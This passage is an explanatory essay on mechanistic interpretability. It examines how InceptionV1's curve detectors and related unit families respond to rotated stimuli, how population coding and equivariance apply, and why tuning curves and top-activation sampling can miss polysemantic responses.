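Cammarata and colleagues couldn't draw every shape, so they chose angles as a test case. Each stimulus was two straight arms that met at a corner, and they varied its orientation and sharpness much as they had varied the curves. If the units responded to anything with the right overall orientation, the heatmap for angles should have looked like the heatmap for curves.

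The strong responses to angles formed two separate lines that touch at one point, which the geometry of the triangle also explains. An angle with orientation θ and bend β contains only two directions, θ − β/2 and θ + β/2, one for each arm. One arm matches the unit's preferred direction φ when θ is φ + β/2 or φ − β/2. These values trace the two sides of the triangle and leave the inside empty. When the bend is shallow, both arms are close to the preferred direction, so the lines merge. The angle looks most like a curve there, and the response is strongest.

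The heatmap also has weaker responses off to one side. Here an arm of the angle again lines up with the unit's preferred curve, but the half of the stimulus that inhibits the unit faces outwards instead of inwards.

Another series of stimuli changes in steps from angles into curves. At each step the strongest response was higher than at the one before, and the empty space between the two lines gradually filled in. This is what one would expect if the unit gathers evidence from every part of a curve, because rounding off a corner adds the directions between those of the two arms. The series is good evidence that the unit responds to shape as well as orientation, since the response rises with the roundness of the stimulus while the orientation stays the same. It also shows that the unit has no sharp boundary between curves and other shapes.

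In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues described the mixed3b detectors as responding to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, and as not firing strongly for straight lines or sharp corners. The later experiments don't contradict this brief account, but they show how it could mislead readers. Sixty pixels is better understood as a typical radius than as a requirement, since the detectors respond over a wide range on either side. The detectors also respond partially to edges, which is consistent with "not strongly". Responses to the best curves reach 24 standard deviations, so a response could be modest by comparison and still be far above the unit's average.

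The photographs might also lead someone to underestimate how strongly curve detectors respond to edges. Pictures of straight lines tended to give pre-activations near zero, but those lines lie at many angles, and a detector responds to edges only in a narrow band of orientations. Only a systematic sweep is likely to include a clean edge at exactly the right orientation.

### Colour, fill and perpendicular lines

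Cammarata and colleagues also varied the appearance of the curves, drawing some as bare lines and others as the edges of filled shapes, and changing the colours. Properties such as lighting and colour had seemed to make little difference to the detectors' responses to photographs, and the tests with drawings confirmed this.

The units are described as only "largely" invariant to such properties. The feature visualizations for curve detectors have bright, opposite hues on the two sides of the curve, and Olah and colleagues noted that the units prefer the two sides to differ in colour. Most likely, this means that a unit responds more when the colour changes at the boundary, largely regardless of which colours they are. The wisps also limit the claim. A unit whose response can shift by several standard deviations when a curve turns very slightly is probably affected by some small changes in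 shading, even if its average response is about the same for red curves as for blue ones.

The feature visualizations also show small lines sticking out from the curve at right angles, both inwards and outwards, like the teeth of a comb. The paper calls this combing. It occurs because the unit responds slightly more to a curve with perpendicular lines along it than to the curve alone. Curve detectors from many networks show combing, including some trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of scenes, instead of ImageNet. The paper also mentions weak evidence of something similar in a neuron from macaque V4.

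There are several proposed explanations for combing, the tendency of curve detectors to respond to lines perpendicular to the curve, but none of them is a clear favourite. One is that manufactured objects often combine a curve with lines that cross or meet it at right angles, as wheels do with their spokes and clock faces with their minute marks. Another is that combing helps the units detect fur in some contexts. A third is that the units may respond best to a sharp change in orientation between the curve and its surroundings, since curves at opposing orientations inhibit them most. Perpendicular lines provide a bigger change than a plain background.

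The last explanation is that combing is a side effect of how the network builds the detector and has no use of its own. A line or curve detector has to distinguish one strong line from a repeating texture of parallel lines. It seems to do this through weak inhibition from lines parallel to the curve. Perpendicular lines, in turn, inhibit edge detectors in conv2d1. Excitation from perpendicular lines might therefore be a way to get limited inhibition without using extra units in the layer below.

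Combing also occurs in line detectors and in basically any shape detector that the network builds from lines. This counts somewhat against the explanation from wheels and clocks, which is mainly about round objects, and fits better with combing being a side effect of how the network builds its detectors. The evidence is far from decisive, because straight objects such as fences, ladders and rulers also have perpendicular lines. One test the authors propose is to check whether combing persists in networks trained to resist adversarial attacks.

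Combing would be hard to discover from a joint tuning curve. When a photograph of a wheel turns, the spokes stay at right angles to the rim, so their contribution to the neuron's response rises and falls with the rim's. A bare arc and an arc with spokes could therefore produce peaks of the same shape and width that differ only in height.

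## Families of units that together cover every orientation

A single curve detector's activation isn't enough to determine a curve's orientation, even when the unit's tuning curve is known exactly. The invented unit from the earlier worked example has the response exp(4(cos(θ − θ_pref) − 1)). If its activation is 0.5, the curve in the image could be 34 degrees to either side of the preferred orientation, or it could be at the preferred orientation but faint, too flat or only partly visible.

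The firing rate of a single neuron in the visual cortex is ambiguous in the same way. *A signature of neural coding at human perceptual limits* models a neuron's average firing rate as the product of two factors, one that depends on the stimulus's contrast and one that depends on its orientation. A faint bar at the neuron's preferred orientation can therefore produce the same moderate firing rate as a high-contrast bar at a slightly different orientation.

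Units with other preferred orientations resolve the ambiguity. The table shows three copies of the invented unit, with preferred orientations 36 degrees apart, under the assumption that halving a curve's strength halves every response.

| Curve in the image | Unit at −36° | Unit at 0° | Unit at 36° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full strength, at 0° | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| Half strength, at 0° | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
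| Full strength, at 34° | 0.07 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Full strength, at −34° | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.07 |

The middle unit responds identically to the last three curves, but its neighbours do not. Weakening the curve leaves the ratios between the responses unchanged, whereas rotating it changes them. If c is the strength of the curve and φ_i is the preferred orientation of unit i, then

log r_i = log c + 4(cos(θ − φ_i) − 1)

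Three such equations, for three different values of φ_i, have only one solution for c and θ.

Units in InceptionV1 would follow this rule only roughly, because a unit's pre-activation is a weighted sum plus a constant, and halving every value in the layer below halves the sum but not the constant. If the constant is negative, a weaker curve also produces a narrower bump.

### Population coding

Neuroscientists call it population coding when many neurons with different tuning curves jointly represent one variable. The classic evidence comes from the motor cortex, which controls movement. The review *Vectorial principles of sensorimotor decoding* describes the early experiments, in which a monkey moved a handle from a central light to one of eight lights on a circle around it. About 75% of the cells that were active during the movements fired most for one direction and gradually less for directions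 further from it, so their tuning curves were bell-shaped.

In *Neuronal Population Coding of Movement Direction* (1986), Georgopoulos, Schwartz and Kettner asked how such broadly tuned cells could specify a direction precisely. They represented each cell by an arrow pointing in its preferred direction, with a length that depended on how much the cell's activity changed during the movement. The sum of the arrows, called the population vector, pointed close to the direction in which the arm moved. The calculation resembles the one for circular variance, except that each arrow represents a different cell instead of a different stimulus angle.

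Georgopoulos, Kettner and Schwartz (1988), in *Primate motor cortex and free arm movements to visual targets*, used 475 cells to describe a code of this kind for reaching movements in three dimensions. They claimed that the population could determine the direction uniquely. The experimenters can recover a direction by adding arrows, but this doesn't show that the brain also adds them.

In *Simple models for reading neuronal population codes*, Seung and Sompolinsky (1993) studied small networks that extract a direction from the noisy responses of direction-tuned sensory neurons. They compared these networks with maximum likelihood, which picks the direction that makes the observed responses most probable.

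Recordings from mouse V1 suggest that a population can separate orientation from brightness even if single neurons do not. In *Independent Encoding of Orientation and Mean Luminance by Mouse Visual Cortex*, about a third of the neurons most informative about one property were also among the most informative about the other. Yet the two properties changed the activity of the whole population in nearly perpendicular directions (the average dot product was 0.08, where 0 is exactly perpendicular), so an observer of all the neurons could tell the two kinds of change apart fairly well.

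Population coding also changes how one should interpret a preferred orientation. *The influence of population size, noise strength and behavioral task* warns that the stimulus a neuron responds to most strongly is not necessarily the one it conveys the most information about. For the invented unit, rotating the stimulus curve by 1 degree from the peak lowers the response by less than 0.1% of the maximum. About 28 degrees from the peak, where the tuning curve is steepest, the same rotation changes the response by about 2% of the maximum. So a unit can be most useful for detecting small rotations of curves that it only moderately prefers, while its neighbours indicate which side of the peak the curve is on.

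### The radial tuning curve

Ten ordinary tuning curves on one set of axes are hard to read, and the heatmaps of orientation against radius take up even more space. To compare whole families across layers, the Circuits researchers introduced the radial tuning curve, a polar plot in which the direction from the centre represents the orientation of the stimulus and the distance from the centre represents the activation. A unit with one preferred orientation traces a single petal, and a second preferred orientation adds a second petal. A unit with no orientation tuning would trace a circle.

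Plotting orientation as a direction, in a polar plot, avoids an arbitrary break in the graph. On ordinary axes, a bump centred at 0 degrees appears half at the left edge and half at the right. But polar plots exaggerate strong responses, because doubling a petal's length without changing its angular width quadruples its area.

InceptionV1 has curve units in four successive layers, starting with conv2d2. Some of the conv2d2 units respond best to several nested curves of increasing radius at the same orientation. The researchers believe these help later units respond to curves with a wide range of radii. Other conv2d2 units respond both to curves and to a line with shorter lines sticking out from it at right angles. The radial tuning curves for this layer show one main petal per unit and a weaker response 180 degrees away, which the researchers call an echo.

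By mixed3a, the network has curve detectors that don't need nested curves. They resemble the ten mixed3b curve detectors in many ways, but they still have echoes, which the mixed3b detectors don't.

Echoes probably arise because opposite curves share some of their parts. An arc that bulges upwards and one that bulges downwards are both nearly horizontal in the middle, so a unit that adds up evidence from short lines would respond somewhat to both. The weights are consistent with this explanation. Olah and colleagues found that earlier curve detectors excite mixed3b curve detectors of the same orientation and inhibit those of the opposite orientation, and this inhibition would tend to remove an echo.

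An echo is easy to overlook on a plot but has a large effect on a selectivity index. Adding an echo with the same shape as the invented unit's main peak and a fifth of its height would raise the unit's circular variance (with n = 1) from 0.14 to 0.42.

The fourth layer, mixed4a, also contains units with curve-like tuning, but the researchers think most of them are better described by the objects they detect. In photographs from the dataset, unit 4a:406 responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant, though its tuning looks like that of a detector for upward-facing curves with puzzling extra responses at two other angles.

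### Gaps, and what it means to tile the circle

The radial tuning curve for mixed3b also shows two large gaps near the top and smaller ones near the bottom, where none of the ten detectors responds strongly. This seems to conflict with Olah and colleagues' claim in *Zoom In* that the curve detectors "tile the full 360 degrees of potential orientations".

Whether the claim is true depends on what "tile" means. Unlike floor tiles, curve detectors overlap, so several units can respond to the same curve. The strictest useful meaning is that the preferred orientations are evenly spaced, which for ten units means one every 36 degrees. The gaps between the preferred orientations of the ten mixed3b detectors rule this out. A weaker meaning is that a curve at any orientation makes at least one unit respond.

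Whether a family leaves a hole depends on how strong a response has to be to count. If the threshold is half a unit's maximum response, the invented unit covers about 68 degrees, and six evenly spaced copies would cover the whole circle. Coverage is wider if any activation above zero counts. Unit 3b:379 stops firing very roughly 45 degrees from its preferred orientation, so units like it would leave a hole only if two neighbouring peaks were more than about 90 degrees apart. A family can therefore have obvious gaps on a radial plot and still respond somewhat to curves at every angle.

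*How Do Neurons Look at the World?* describes an idealised textbook family, in which every neuron has the same bell-shaped tuning curve and only the peak's position differs. Ten copies of the invented unit, spaced 36 degrees apart, make such a family with no gaps. At one unit's preferred orientation, that unit contributes 1, its two neighbours about 0.47 each, the next two about 0.06 each, and the others almost nothing, for a total of about 2.07. This total varies by less than 0.02% around the whole circle, so a unit in the next layer that added the ten responses with equal weights would respond almost equally to a curve at any orientation.

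| Orientation of the curve | Total for ten units | Total without the unit at 0° |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2.07 | 1.07 |
| 18° | 2.07 | 1.25 |
| 36° | 2.07 | 1.60 |
| 180° | 2.07 | 2.07 |

If the unit at 0 degrees is missing, the total there falls only to about 1.07, because each neighbour still responds at about 0.47 of its peak. If two adjacent units are missing, the total midway between their preferred orientations falls much further, to about 0.43, and the nearest remaining units respond there at only 0.19 of their peak.

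A missing unit can also distort an estimate of the angle. With all ten units, the population vector points almost exactly at the orientation of the curve. Without the unit at 0 degrees, a curve at 18 degrees produces a vector that points at about 32 degrees, because the missing arrow would have pulled the sum towards 0. An observer who knew the nine remaining tuning curves could correct for this by finding the angle that best fits the responses. Later layers might make a similar correction through their weights, so a gap in the family doesn't necessarily cause errors later in the network.

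The number of units a family needs also depends on the width of their tuning curves. *Efficient sensory coding of multidimensional stimuli* explains that a single neuron with a broad tuning curve covers many stimulus values, but its response changes slowly, which makes nearby values harder to tell apart. A neuron with a narrow curve gives precise information but leaves most values uncovered. A family of narrow units can have both precision and full coverage, but only if the layer has enough units.

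### Double curve detectors

Mixed3b also contains double curve detectors, which respond to curves at two quite different orientations. The Circuits researchers found that these units help to fill the gaps left by the ten curve detectors, which partly explains the gaps. The claim of full coverage is therefore more plausible for the layer as a whole than for the ten units that the researchers usually call the curve family.

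Using one unit for two orientations saves space but makes its activation more ambiguous. Neuroscientists have studied the same trade-off. An eLife assessment of *Are single-peaked tuning curves tuned for speed rather than accuracy?* notes that tuning curves with several peaks are best by Fisher information, a standard measure of precision, but neurons in early sensory areas typically have one peak. The paper's explanation is that neurons with several peaks are likely to cause catastrophic errors when there is little time to respond, because an observer with only a few spikes may choose the wrong peak and be wrong by a large angle.

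InceptionV1 has no random spikes, so this explanation doesn't directly apply. A double curve detector responds to two orientations, so other units are still needed to distinguish them. Single curve detectors on either side of a gap could do this, since one of them would probably respond weakly to a curve inside the gap and not at all to a curve at the double curve detector's other preferred orientation. But other units respond least to curves in a gap, so this evidence would be weak.

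The network may also represent the missing orientations in combinations of units. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that identifies such combinations, and found some that detect curves at several of the missing orientations.

### Equivariance

The curve family also has a more precise mathematical property, which coverage alone doesn't guarantee. A function f is equivariant if transforming its input has the same effect as transforming its output in a corresponding way:

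f(g · x) = g · f(x)

Here x is an image, g is a transformation, and f(x) is the list of activations the image produces. The standard example is moving an image sideways. In a convolutional network, each unit applies the same weights everywhere, so the activations move sideways too. There are some complications, such as layers that skip positions.

Nobody designed InceptionV1 to treat rotation in this way. To describe what it learned, Olah and colleagues use the ten-fold rotation group, written Z₁₀, which consists of ten rotations in steps of 36 degrees. They let f(x) be the list of the ten curve detectors' activations at one position. Rotating the image around that position should move each activation to the detector with the corresponding orientation. For the idealised family, a curve at 0 degrees gives the list

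(1.00, 0.47, 0.06, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.00, 0.01, 0.06, 0.47)

and rotating the curve by 36 degrees gives

(0.47, 1.00, 0.47, 0.06, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.00, 0.01, 0.06)

The numbers are the same, but each has moved along one place, and the last has moved to the front. A rotation of 10 degrees instead changes the numbers themselves. The group contains only the ten rotations that take one preferred orientation to another.

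Equivariance is neither necessary nor sufficient for a family of units to cover every orientation. Ten units, each responding only within 5 degrees of its peak, could be perfectly equivariant under Z₁₀ and still not respond to a curve halfway between two peaks. Conversely, ten units with differently shaped tuning curves could cover every orientation without being rotated copies of one another.

Olah and colleagues claim only that the curve family approximately satisfies the definition. They mention that some families have "holes" where a transformed unit is missing, and that others involve sets of transformations too loosely structured to form a group. Individual units can also have small exceptions or slightly different connections, which someone could miss if they studied one unit carefully and assumed the rest were exact copies.

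They also tested whether the families would appear in a network designed to be equivariant. They trained a network loosely based on InceptionV1 in which half the units had to come in 16 rotated copies and the other half had to be insensitive to rotation. It classified photographs very poorly because they had not tried to tune it, but it learned counterparts of several large mixed3b families, including curve detectors, object-boundary detectors and detectors of parted fur.

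Olah and colleagues count this as a successful prediction. It is good evidence that these features are useful to an image classifier and that the families aren't just patterns researchers have read into one network. It doesn't explain the spacing of the ten natural curve detectors, because the designers chose the number of copies and their angles in advance.

### High-low frequency detectors

High-low frequency detectors are a more surprising family than curve detectors. Curves are an obvious thing for a vision network to detect, so a reader might suspect that researchers found a tidy family of curve detectors because they were looking for one. The fifteen high-low frequency detectors in mixed3a respond to a finely detailed pattern on one side and a smooth or blurry pattern on the other. Many of the photographs that excite them show a textured object in focus, such as the feathers on a hummingbird's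 head, against a blurred background.

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* measured the tuning of fifteen units using drawings with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other. The researchers rotated the drawings. They also varied the ratio between the two frequencies, partly because they didn't know how large the difference had to be to activate a unit. Varying the ratio also served as a check, since a preference for one angle would be less convincing if it appeared at only one ratio. Each unit clearly preferred a limited range of orientations, and together the fifteen covered the full circle.

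The tuning of a high-low frequency detector has a period of 360 degrees because half a turn swaps the fine and coarse patterns. Many units in the next layer respond regardless of which side has the finer pattern. For example, the vertical boundary detector mixed3b:345 receives strong excitation from high-low frequency detectors for vertical boundaries, whichever side is finer. The combined input from these detectors therefore depends on the boundary's orientation, which repeats every 180 degrees.

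Similar families exist in the image classifiers AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, all about a third of the way through the network. The preferred orientations vary slightly, but each family covers the whole circle. This suggests full coverage is a common result of training on photographs, while the exact preferred orientations are partly accidental. Full coverage also makes sense for the task, since the edge of an object in a photograph can point in any direction.

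### Lines, colours and other families

Line and edge detectors form families too. Since their tuning repeats every 180 degrees, ten evenly spaced line detectors would be 18 degrees apart instead of 36. If their tuning curves were as wide in degrees as the curve detectors', about twice as many units would respond to each stimulus.

Some families vary in a property other than an angle in the image, such as hue. Colour centre-surround units respond to one hue in the middle of a region and the opposite hue around it, and different units prefer different hues. Olah and colleagues found such units as late as the seventh or eighth layer. Hues form a circle, so a radial tuning curve works for these units too, with the direction from the centre representing hue.

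Colour contrast units respond to one hue on one side and the opposite hue on the other, so each has a preferred hue and a preferred orientation. Moving the hue halfway around the colour wheel swaps the two colours, and so does rotating the image by 180 degrees. A grid of ten hues and ten orientations therefore contains only 50 different stimuli, and a tuning curve for either property depends on the value of the other.

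Other families don't form a closed loop. Circle detectors come in many sizes, usually small in early layers and large in later ones, so the family has a smallest and a largest member. In the middle layers, rotated copies become less common and mirror-image pairs become more common, such as detectors for left-facing and right-facing dog snouts. A plot of responses against left and right would have only two points, too few for a bell-shaped tuning curve.

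### Clusters or conveniences

The Circuits researchers sorted the units of the first five layers into families by hand and gave some units only a few minutes of attention. They suspected that some families were real, but they described many others as categories of convenience or said they had little confidence in them. They left open whether the families reflect fundamental clusters or a classification that is useful to people but somewhat arbitrary.

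The rotation experiments make a strong case for treating curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors as families, because they test membership independently. If a stimulus excites one unit in the family, a rotated copy should excite another. There is no comparable test for a family of units that respond to miscellaneous textures.

In *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, Gorton (2024) looked for families automatically by recording how mixed3b responded to each image under 32 transformations (16 rotations and their mirror images) and training a network to find recurring features in the combined responses. Each learned feature showed how the layer's response to it changed under every transformation. Curve features matched themselves only after a full turn, while a line feature also matched itself after half a turn, in agreement with the earlier work.

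Gorton then measured how similar each pair of features was after rotating or reflecting one to match the other as closely as possible. On a two-dimensional map based on these similarities, the features formed distinct clusters that largely corresponded to the hand-made families. The divisions between families were much less obvious on a map of features from an ordinary sparse autoencoder.

The result supports the idea that at least some of the families are real, but the method partly favours that conclusion. The similarity measure ignores rotation and reflection, so it groups rotated copies of the same feature by design. It doesn't force curves to separate from boundaries or textures, so those divisions are more informative, although Gorton judged them by looking at the map. The cluster for divots and corners formed a spectrum from angular shapes to curved ones rather than a neat category.

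## Responses outside the preferred stimulus

Experiments with rotated curves can establish how a whole family of units responds to curves at every angle and still not reveal whether those units respond to anything else. This leads to the main objection to describing a unit by its tuning curve:

1. A tuning curve records a unit's responses only to the stimuli that the experimenter chose.
2. Those responses place few limits on how the unit responds to other kinds of stimulus.
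3. A unit that detects curves and nothing else can therefore have the same tuning curve as a unit that detects curves and something unrelated.
4. So a clean tuning curve can't show that a unit has only one function.

A neuron's tuning curve does little to constrain its other responses, even though the same weights produce all of them. A curve detector in mixed3b takes input from 5 by 5 positions in each of the 256 units of mixed3a, so it has 6,400 weights. A drawing of a black curve probably leaves many mixed3a units at zero, such as those that respond to particular colours or textures. The weights from those units could then be quite different without changing the tuning curve.

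It is easy to construct a unit that illustrates the problem. Let its response to an image x be

r(x) = r_curve(x) + r_car(x)

Here r_curve is the invented curve detector from the earlier examples, and r_car is 1 for the front of a car and 0 for every drawing of a curve. The unit has the same orientation tuning curve as the pure detector, so every index calculated from it is also the same. Varying the radius or colour of the drawings wouldn't reveal the difference either.

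A tuning curve shows how likely the unit is to fire when a curve is present. Calling the unit a curve detector usually also implies that a curve is likely to be present when the unit fires, which depends on what else excites the unit and how common those things are. If car fronts were four times as common in photographs as curves near the preferred orientation, 80% of this unit's strong responses would come from cars.

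### Cats, cars and cups

InceptionV1 contains units much like the invented one. The best known is 4e:55, a unit in layer mixed4e that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things and pure if it responds to only one. They argue that 4e:55 isn't detecting a subtle property shared by cats and cars, because its feature visualizations show the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and shiny car fronts separately.

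Units with several meanings make a network's weights harder to interpret. If a unit with five meanings connects to another unit with five meanings, the connection between them could represent any of 25 relationships.

A unit can respond to pictures that look different without being polysemantic. InceptionV1 has a unit that detects dog heads whether they face left or right, and "dog head" covers both cases. Whether two stimuli are unrelated is partly a matter of judgement. The Circuits researchers prefer to describe unit 4a:406, which responds to the tops of cups and pans, as having a single function, detecting tilted circles, although the extra responses in its tuning curve might suggest that it is polysemantic.

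A circle seen at a slant looks like an ellipse, whose outline includes arcs facing in every direction. The extra responses may occur when a drawn curve matches another part of that outline. If so, the tuning curve made one function look like several. It would cause the opposite mistake with the curve-and-car unit.

### Superposition

Olah and colleagues think polysemantic units result from superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units by spreading features over combinations of units. In their example, a unit in mixed4c detects cars from windows at the top of its patch and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several units that seem mainly to detect dogs, rather than keeping a pure car detector.

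A small invented layer shows how this can save units. Suppose four units represent six features, and each feature activates a different pair of units with a strength of 1. A unit in the next layer can detect the feature that activates units 1 and 2 by computing

max(0, a₁ + a₂ − 1)

The result is 1 if that feature is present and 0 if one of the other five is present instead. Four pure units could represent only four features this way.

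The drawback is that each of the four units now responds to three unrelated features. The scheme also fails when certain features appear together. If one feature activates units 1 and 3 while another activates units 2 and 4, all four units are active and the formula gives 1, even though the feature it should detect is absent. Olah and colleagues therefore expect superposition to work well for cars and dogs as long as the two don't appear together. Larger layers have much more room for superposition, because a layer of n units has only n exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n.

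The network had already built a pure car detector before mixing cars with dogs, so Olah and colleagues suggest that polysemantic units are "in some sense, deliberate". The example is good evidence that the network can separate the two features, but weaker evidence about why it combines them. Olah and colleagues say they believe that combining features saves units, but they don't present this as a tested result. Later researchers have tried to separate such mixtures with sparse autoencoders.

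If superposition is the cause, a unit's secondary stimulus should seldom appear in the same place as its main one. Someone who studies a curve detector by altering pictures of curves would therefore be unlikely to come across the secondary stimulus.

### Are the curve detectors pure?

The Circuits researchers claimed that the mixed3b curve detectors are pure, meaning that the units have no meaningful secondary function. They didn't rely on tuning curves to support this claim. They didn't count the weak responses to edges and angles as a secondary function, because they regarded those responses as a natural result of how the network detects curves.

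Part of their evidence comes from feature visualization. The ordinary method may keep finding one effective kind of image and miss the others, so the researchers added a diversity term, which rewards differences between the generated images. For a unit like 4e:55, this should produce some cats and some cars. For the curve detectors, it still produced curves every time. This is strong evidence against a second kind of stimulus that excites the units about as much as curves do, but much weaker evidence against one that excites them half as much, because the optimisation always favours the strongest response.

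The researchers looked for weaker secondary responses in 3b:379 by examining photographs from across its whole range of activations. They sampled a fixed number of images at random from each band of activation, so that rare, strong activations were well represented. Nick Cammarata then sorted more than 800 of these images by hand into four groups, without seeing the activations.

| Label | What the image contains |
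|---|---|
| Curve | A curve at about the unit's preferred orientation, crossing most of the image |
| Imperfect curve | A similar curve with a significant defect, such as being too flat, interrupted by an angle or slightly off-orientation |
| Unrelated | No curve |
| Opposing curve | A curve more than 45 degrees from the preferred orientation |

The researchers compared the labels with the activations and found that the groups separated cleanly, with strong activations coming reliably from curves. But Cammarata also found no suitable curve in many of the images that activated the unit. Most of these activations were weak, and weak activations are far more common than strong ones.

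### How much the weak activations matter

Most activations of 3b:379 are small, because their strengths follow an exponential distribution. The unit looks like an almost perfect curve detector when only its strongest activations are counted, but hardly like one when all activations count equally, because the weak ones dominate.

The researchers chose a compromise called the contribution to expected value. A unit's expected activation is its average over all the cases in the dataset:

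E[a] = Σ a · p(a)

The contribution of activation level a is a · p(a), where p(a) is the share of cases with that activation. Cases in which the unit doesn't fire contribute nothing, and the rest count in proportion to their activation. The researchers regard this as a rough measure of how much each level influences the rest of the network.

The effect of this weighting is easy to calculate for an exponential distribution. The table gives activations as multiples of m, the average activation when the unit fires.

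| Activations above | Share of all firings | Share of expected activation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5m | 61% | 91% |
| m | 37% | 74% |
| 2m | 14% | 41% |
| 3m | 5% | 20% |
| 5m | 0.7% | 4% |

Curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the expected activation of neuron 3b:379. The researchers call this measure conservative because strong activations may have a disproportionately large effect. For example, some layers pass on only the largest value in each neighbourhood.

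In the experiments with drawn curves, the strongest responses, at 24 standard deviations above the average, correspond to about 11m. By the same calculation, activations that strong make up only about 0.02% of the expected activation.

### The other 45 per cent

A score of 55% doesn't by itself show that the unit is pure. A unit that got the other 45% of its expected activation from car fronts would have the same score. The four labels wouldn't reveal the difference, because a car front and a patch of grass would both be labeled "unrelated".

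The researchers think the remainder comes from labelling errors and from noisy images that make the unit misfire. To support this, they used attribution to calculate how much each unit in the layer below contributed to a response. The pre-activation is a weighted sum of values from mixed3a, so multiplying each value by its weight gives its contribution. For curve detectors, this calculation ignores an intermediate step that has its own rectifier. They then used feature visualization to turn the contributions into a picture.

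Attribution showed faint curves in many of the images that Cammarata hadn't labelled as curves. He had found faint curves hard to judge because, after hundreds of similar images, he began to see afterimages and couldn't tell whether a curve was really there. The researchers conclude that in these cases 3b:379 seems to be "a superhuman curve detector".

Attribution can't show whether a faint curve is really in the scene or is an error that 3b:379 inherited from the layer below. The network builds the unit mainly from earlier curve and line detectors, so attribution will tend to show curves even if those detectors responded by mistake to some texture. But attribution is useful evidence against a separate secondary function. If car fronts excited the unit through detectors of wheels or shiny surfaces, the attribution should have shown those instead of curves.

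Olah and colleagues also saw nothing in the weights to suggest a second cause of firing, although they didn't understand the role of many small weights.

The labelling is also limited to one of the ten units, which the researchers chose to concentrate on because some of the experiments took a lot of manual work. One of the paper's authors did all the labelling. Hiding the activations kept him from fitting the labels to them directly, but he knew what the unit was supposed to detect. A second labeller with no stake in the result would have shown how much the boundary between an imperfect curve and an unrelated image depends on who draws it.

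A sample of this size can rule out only fairly common secondary functions. If some other stimulus caused 2% of the activations in a band, 50 images sampled from that band would have a 36% chance of including no example of it, and a single example would look like noise. The researchers acknowledge this limit and say only that any secondary function would have to be rare.

These results are still strong evidence that 3b:379 is a curve detector. It passed all of the tests reasonably well, whereas a polysemantic unit like 4e:55 would have failed several. There is less evidence for the other nine curve detectors, but their similar feature visualizations and orderly tuning make it unlikely that 3b:379 is an exception.

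### Why the strongest examples can mislead

All the labelled photographs came from ImageNet, and a unit can look simple on one dataset and different on another. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found an example in BERT, a language model from Google. The questions from the website Quora that most activated neuron 221 of its last layer were about the meanings of songs. In sentences from Wikipedia, the neuron seemed to respond to historical events or to sentences that began with a date. The sentences from novels that most activated it described people taking out or handling objects.

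Two annotators looked for patterns in the top ten sentences for each of several randomly selected neurons. Both found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets, compared with 4 of 29 sets of random sentences. The annotators didn't know which sets were random, so wishful thinking is unlikely to explain the difference. Across four datasets, each neuron showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns.

Part of the explanation is that each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, where similar sentences lie close together. The sentences furthest along any direction will therefore probably resemble one another, whatever that direction represents. Consistent with this, random combinations of neurons produced patterns about as often as single neurons did.

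The result probably doesn't apply in full to curve detectors. As a picture rotates, activation passes from one detector to the next in an orderly way, which accidental clustering wouldn't produce. But the advice that Bolukbasi and colleagues draw from the result, to test an interpretation on several datasets, does apply. A unit that responded to printed letters or medical scans as well as curves could seem to respond only to curves in a dataset with few examples of either. The Circuits researchers found curve detectors in networks trained on Places365, which shows that other networks learn similar units but not that 3b:379 responds the same way to other pictures.

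Sampling the whole range of activations, as was done for 3b:379, remains less common than looking at only the strongest ones. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) uses a vision-language model to classify vision neurons as polysemantic or not, based on the 20 images out of 50,000 that activate each neuron most. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) examines the top 50 samples for each neuron and describes a neuron that responds to both people and brackets.

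These methods work well when a neuron responds about equally to its different stimuli, but they can fail completely when it doesn't. For example, suppose a unit fires for 2,500 curves and 2,500 cars in a collection of 50,000 images. Activations for both are exponentially distributed, but the average for cars is half the average for curves. Cars then cause half of the firings but contribute only a third of the expected activation.

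| Top images inspected | Expected number of cars among them |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 1 |
| 100 | 4 |
| 500 | 73 |

The top 20 images would usually show only curves. The top 50 would typically include about one car, which is easy to dismiss as an error.

*DUNE* (2026), which describes a method for splitting polysemantic vision units into their separate concepts, acknowledges part of this problem by noting that including a broader range of activation strengths may capture more of the concepts a unit encodes. The method still relies on those concepts appearing among the image regions that activate the unit most strongly. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) also starts from the patches with the highest activations, but then intervenes on patches to check whether the concepts identified affect the neuron.

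Researchers don't fully agree on what counts as polysemantic, either. Olah and colleagues define the term by what a unit responds to. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how AI models work internally, adds a causal condition. A neuron must activate strongly for two distinct concepts, and changing those activations must influence the model's behaviour for both. By that definition, a curve detector's response to cars would count only if it was strong and later layers used it. The weak activations of 3b:379 would be hard to classify, since nobody has tested whether they affect the network's output.

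### The same problem in the brain

Physiologists face this objection too and have far fewer ways to answer it. In lecture slides from 2004, Bruno Olshausen, a neuroscientist whom Olah and colleagues thank in *Zoom In*, listed five problems with the standard view of V1, starting with biased sampling and biased stimuli.

Recorded neurons are a biased sample, because electrodes pick up neurons with large electrical spikes more easily than others, and experimenters tend to keep the ones that fire at high rates and respond visibly to the stimuli. Ringach and colleagues made this selection explicit by requiring that cells fire well in response to stripes. The neurons that remain may be unusually well suited to description by a tuning curve. Biased stimuli add to the problem, because bars, spots and gratings cannot reveal kinds of selectivity that they do not test.

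Researchers can record every unit in a network, so their sampling need not be biased, but they still choose which units to study closely. The ten curve detectors make up about 2% of mixed3b, and the Circuits researchers found many other units in that layer hard to describe. Some seemed to be early steps toward detecting animal parts but still responded to many other things. The purity of 3b:379 is therefore weak evidence of how common pure units are.

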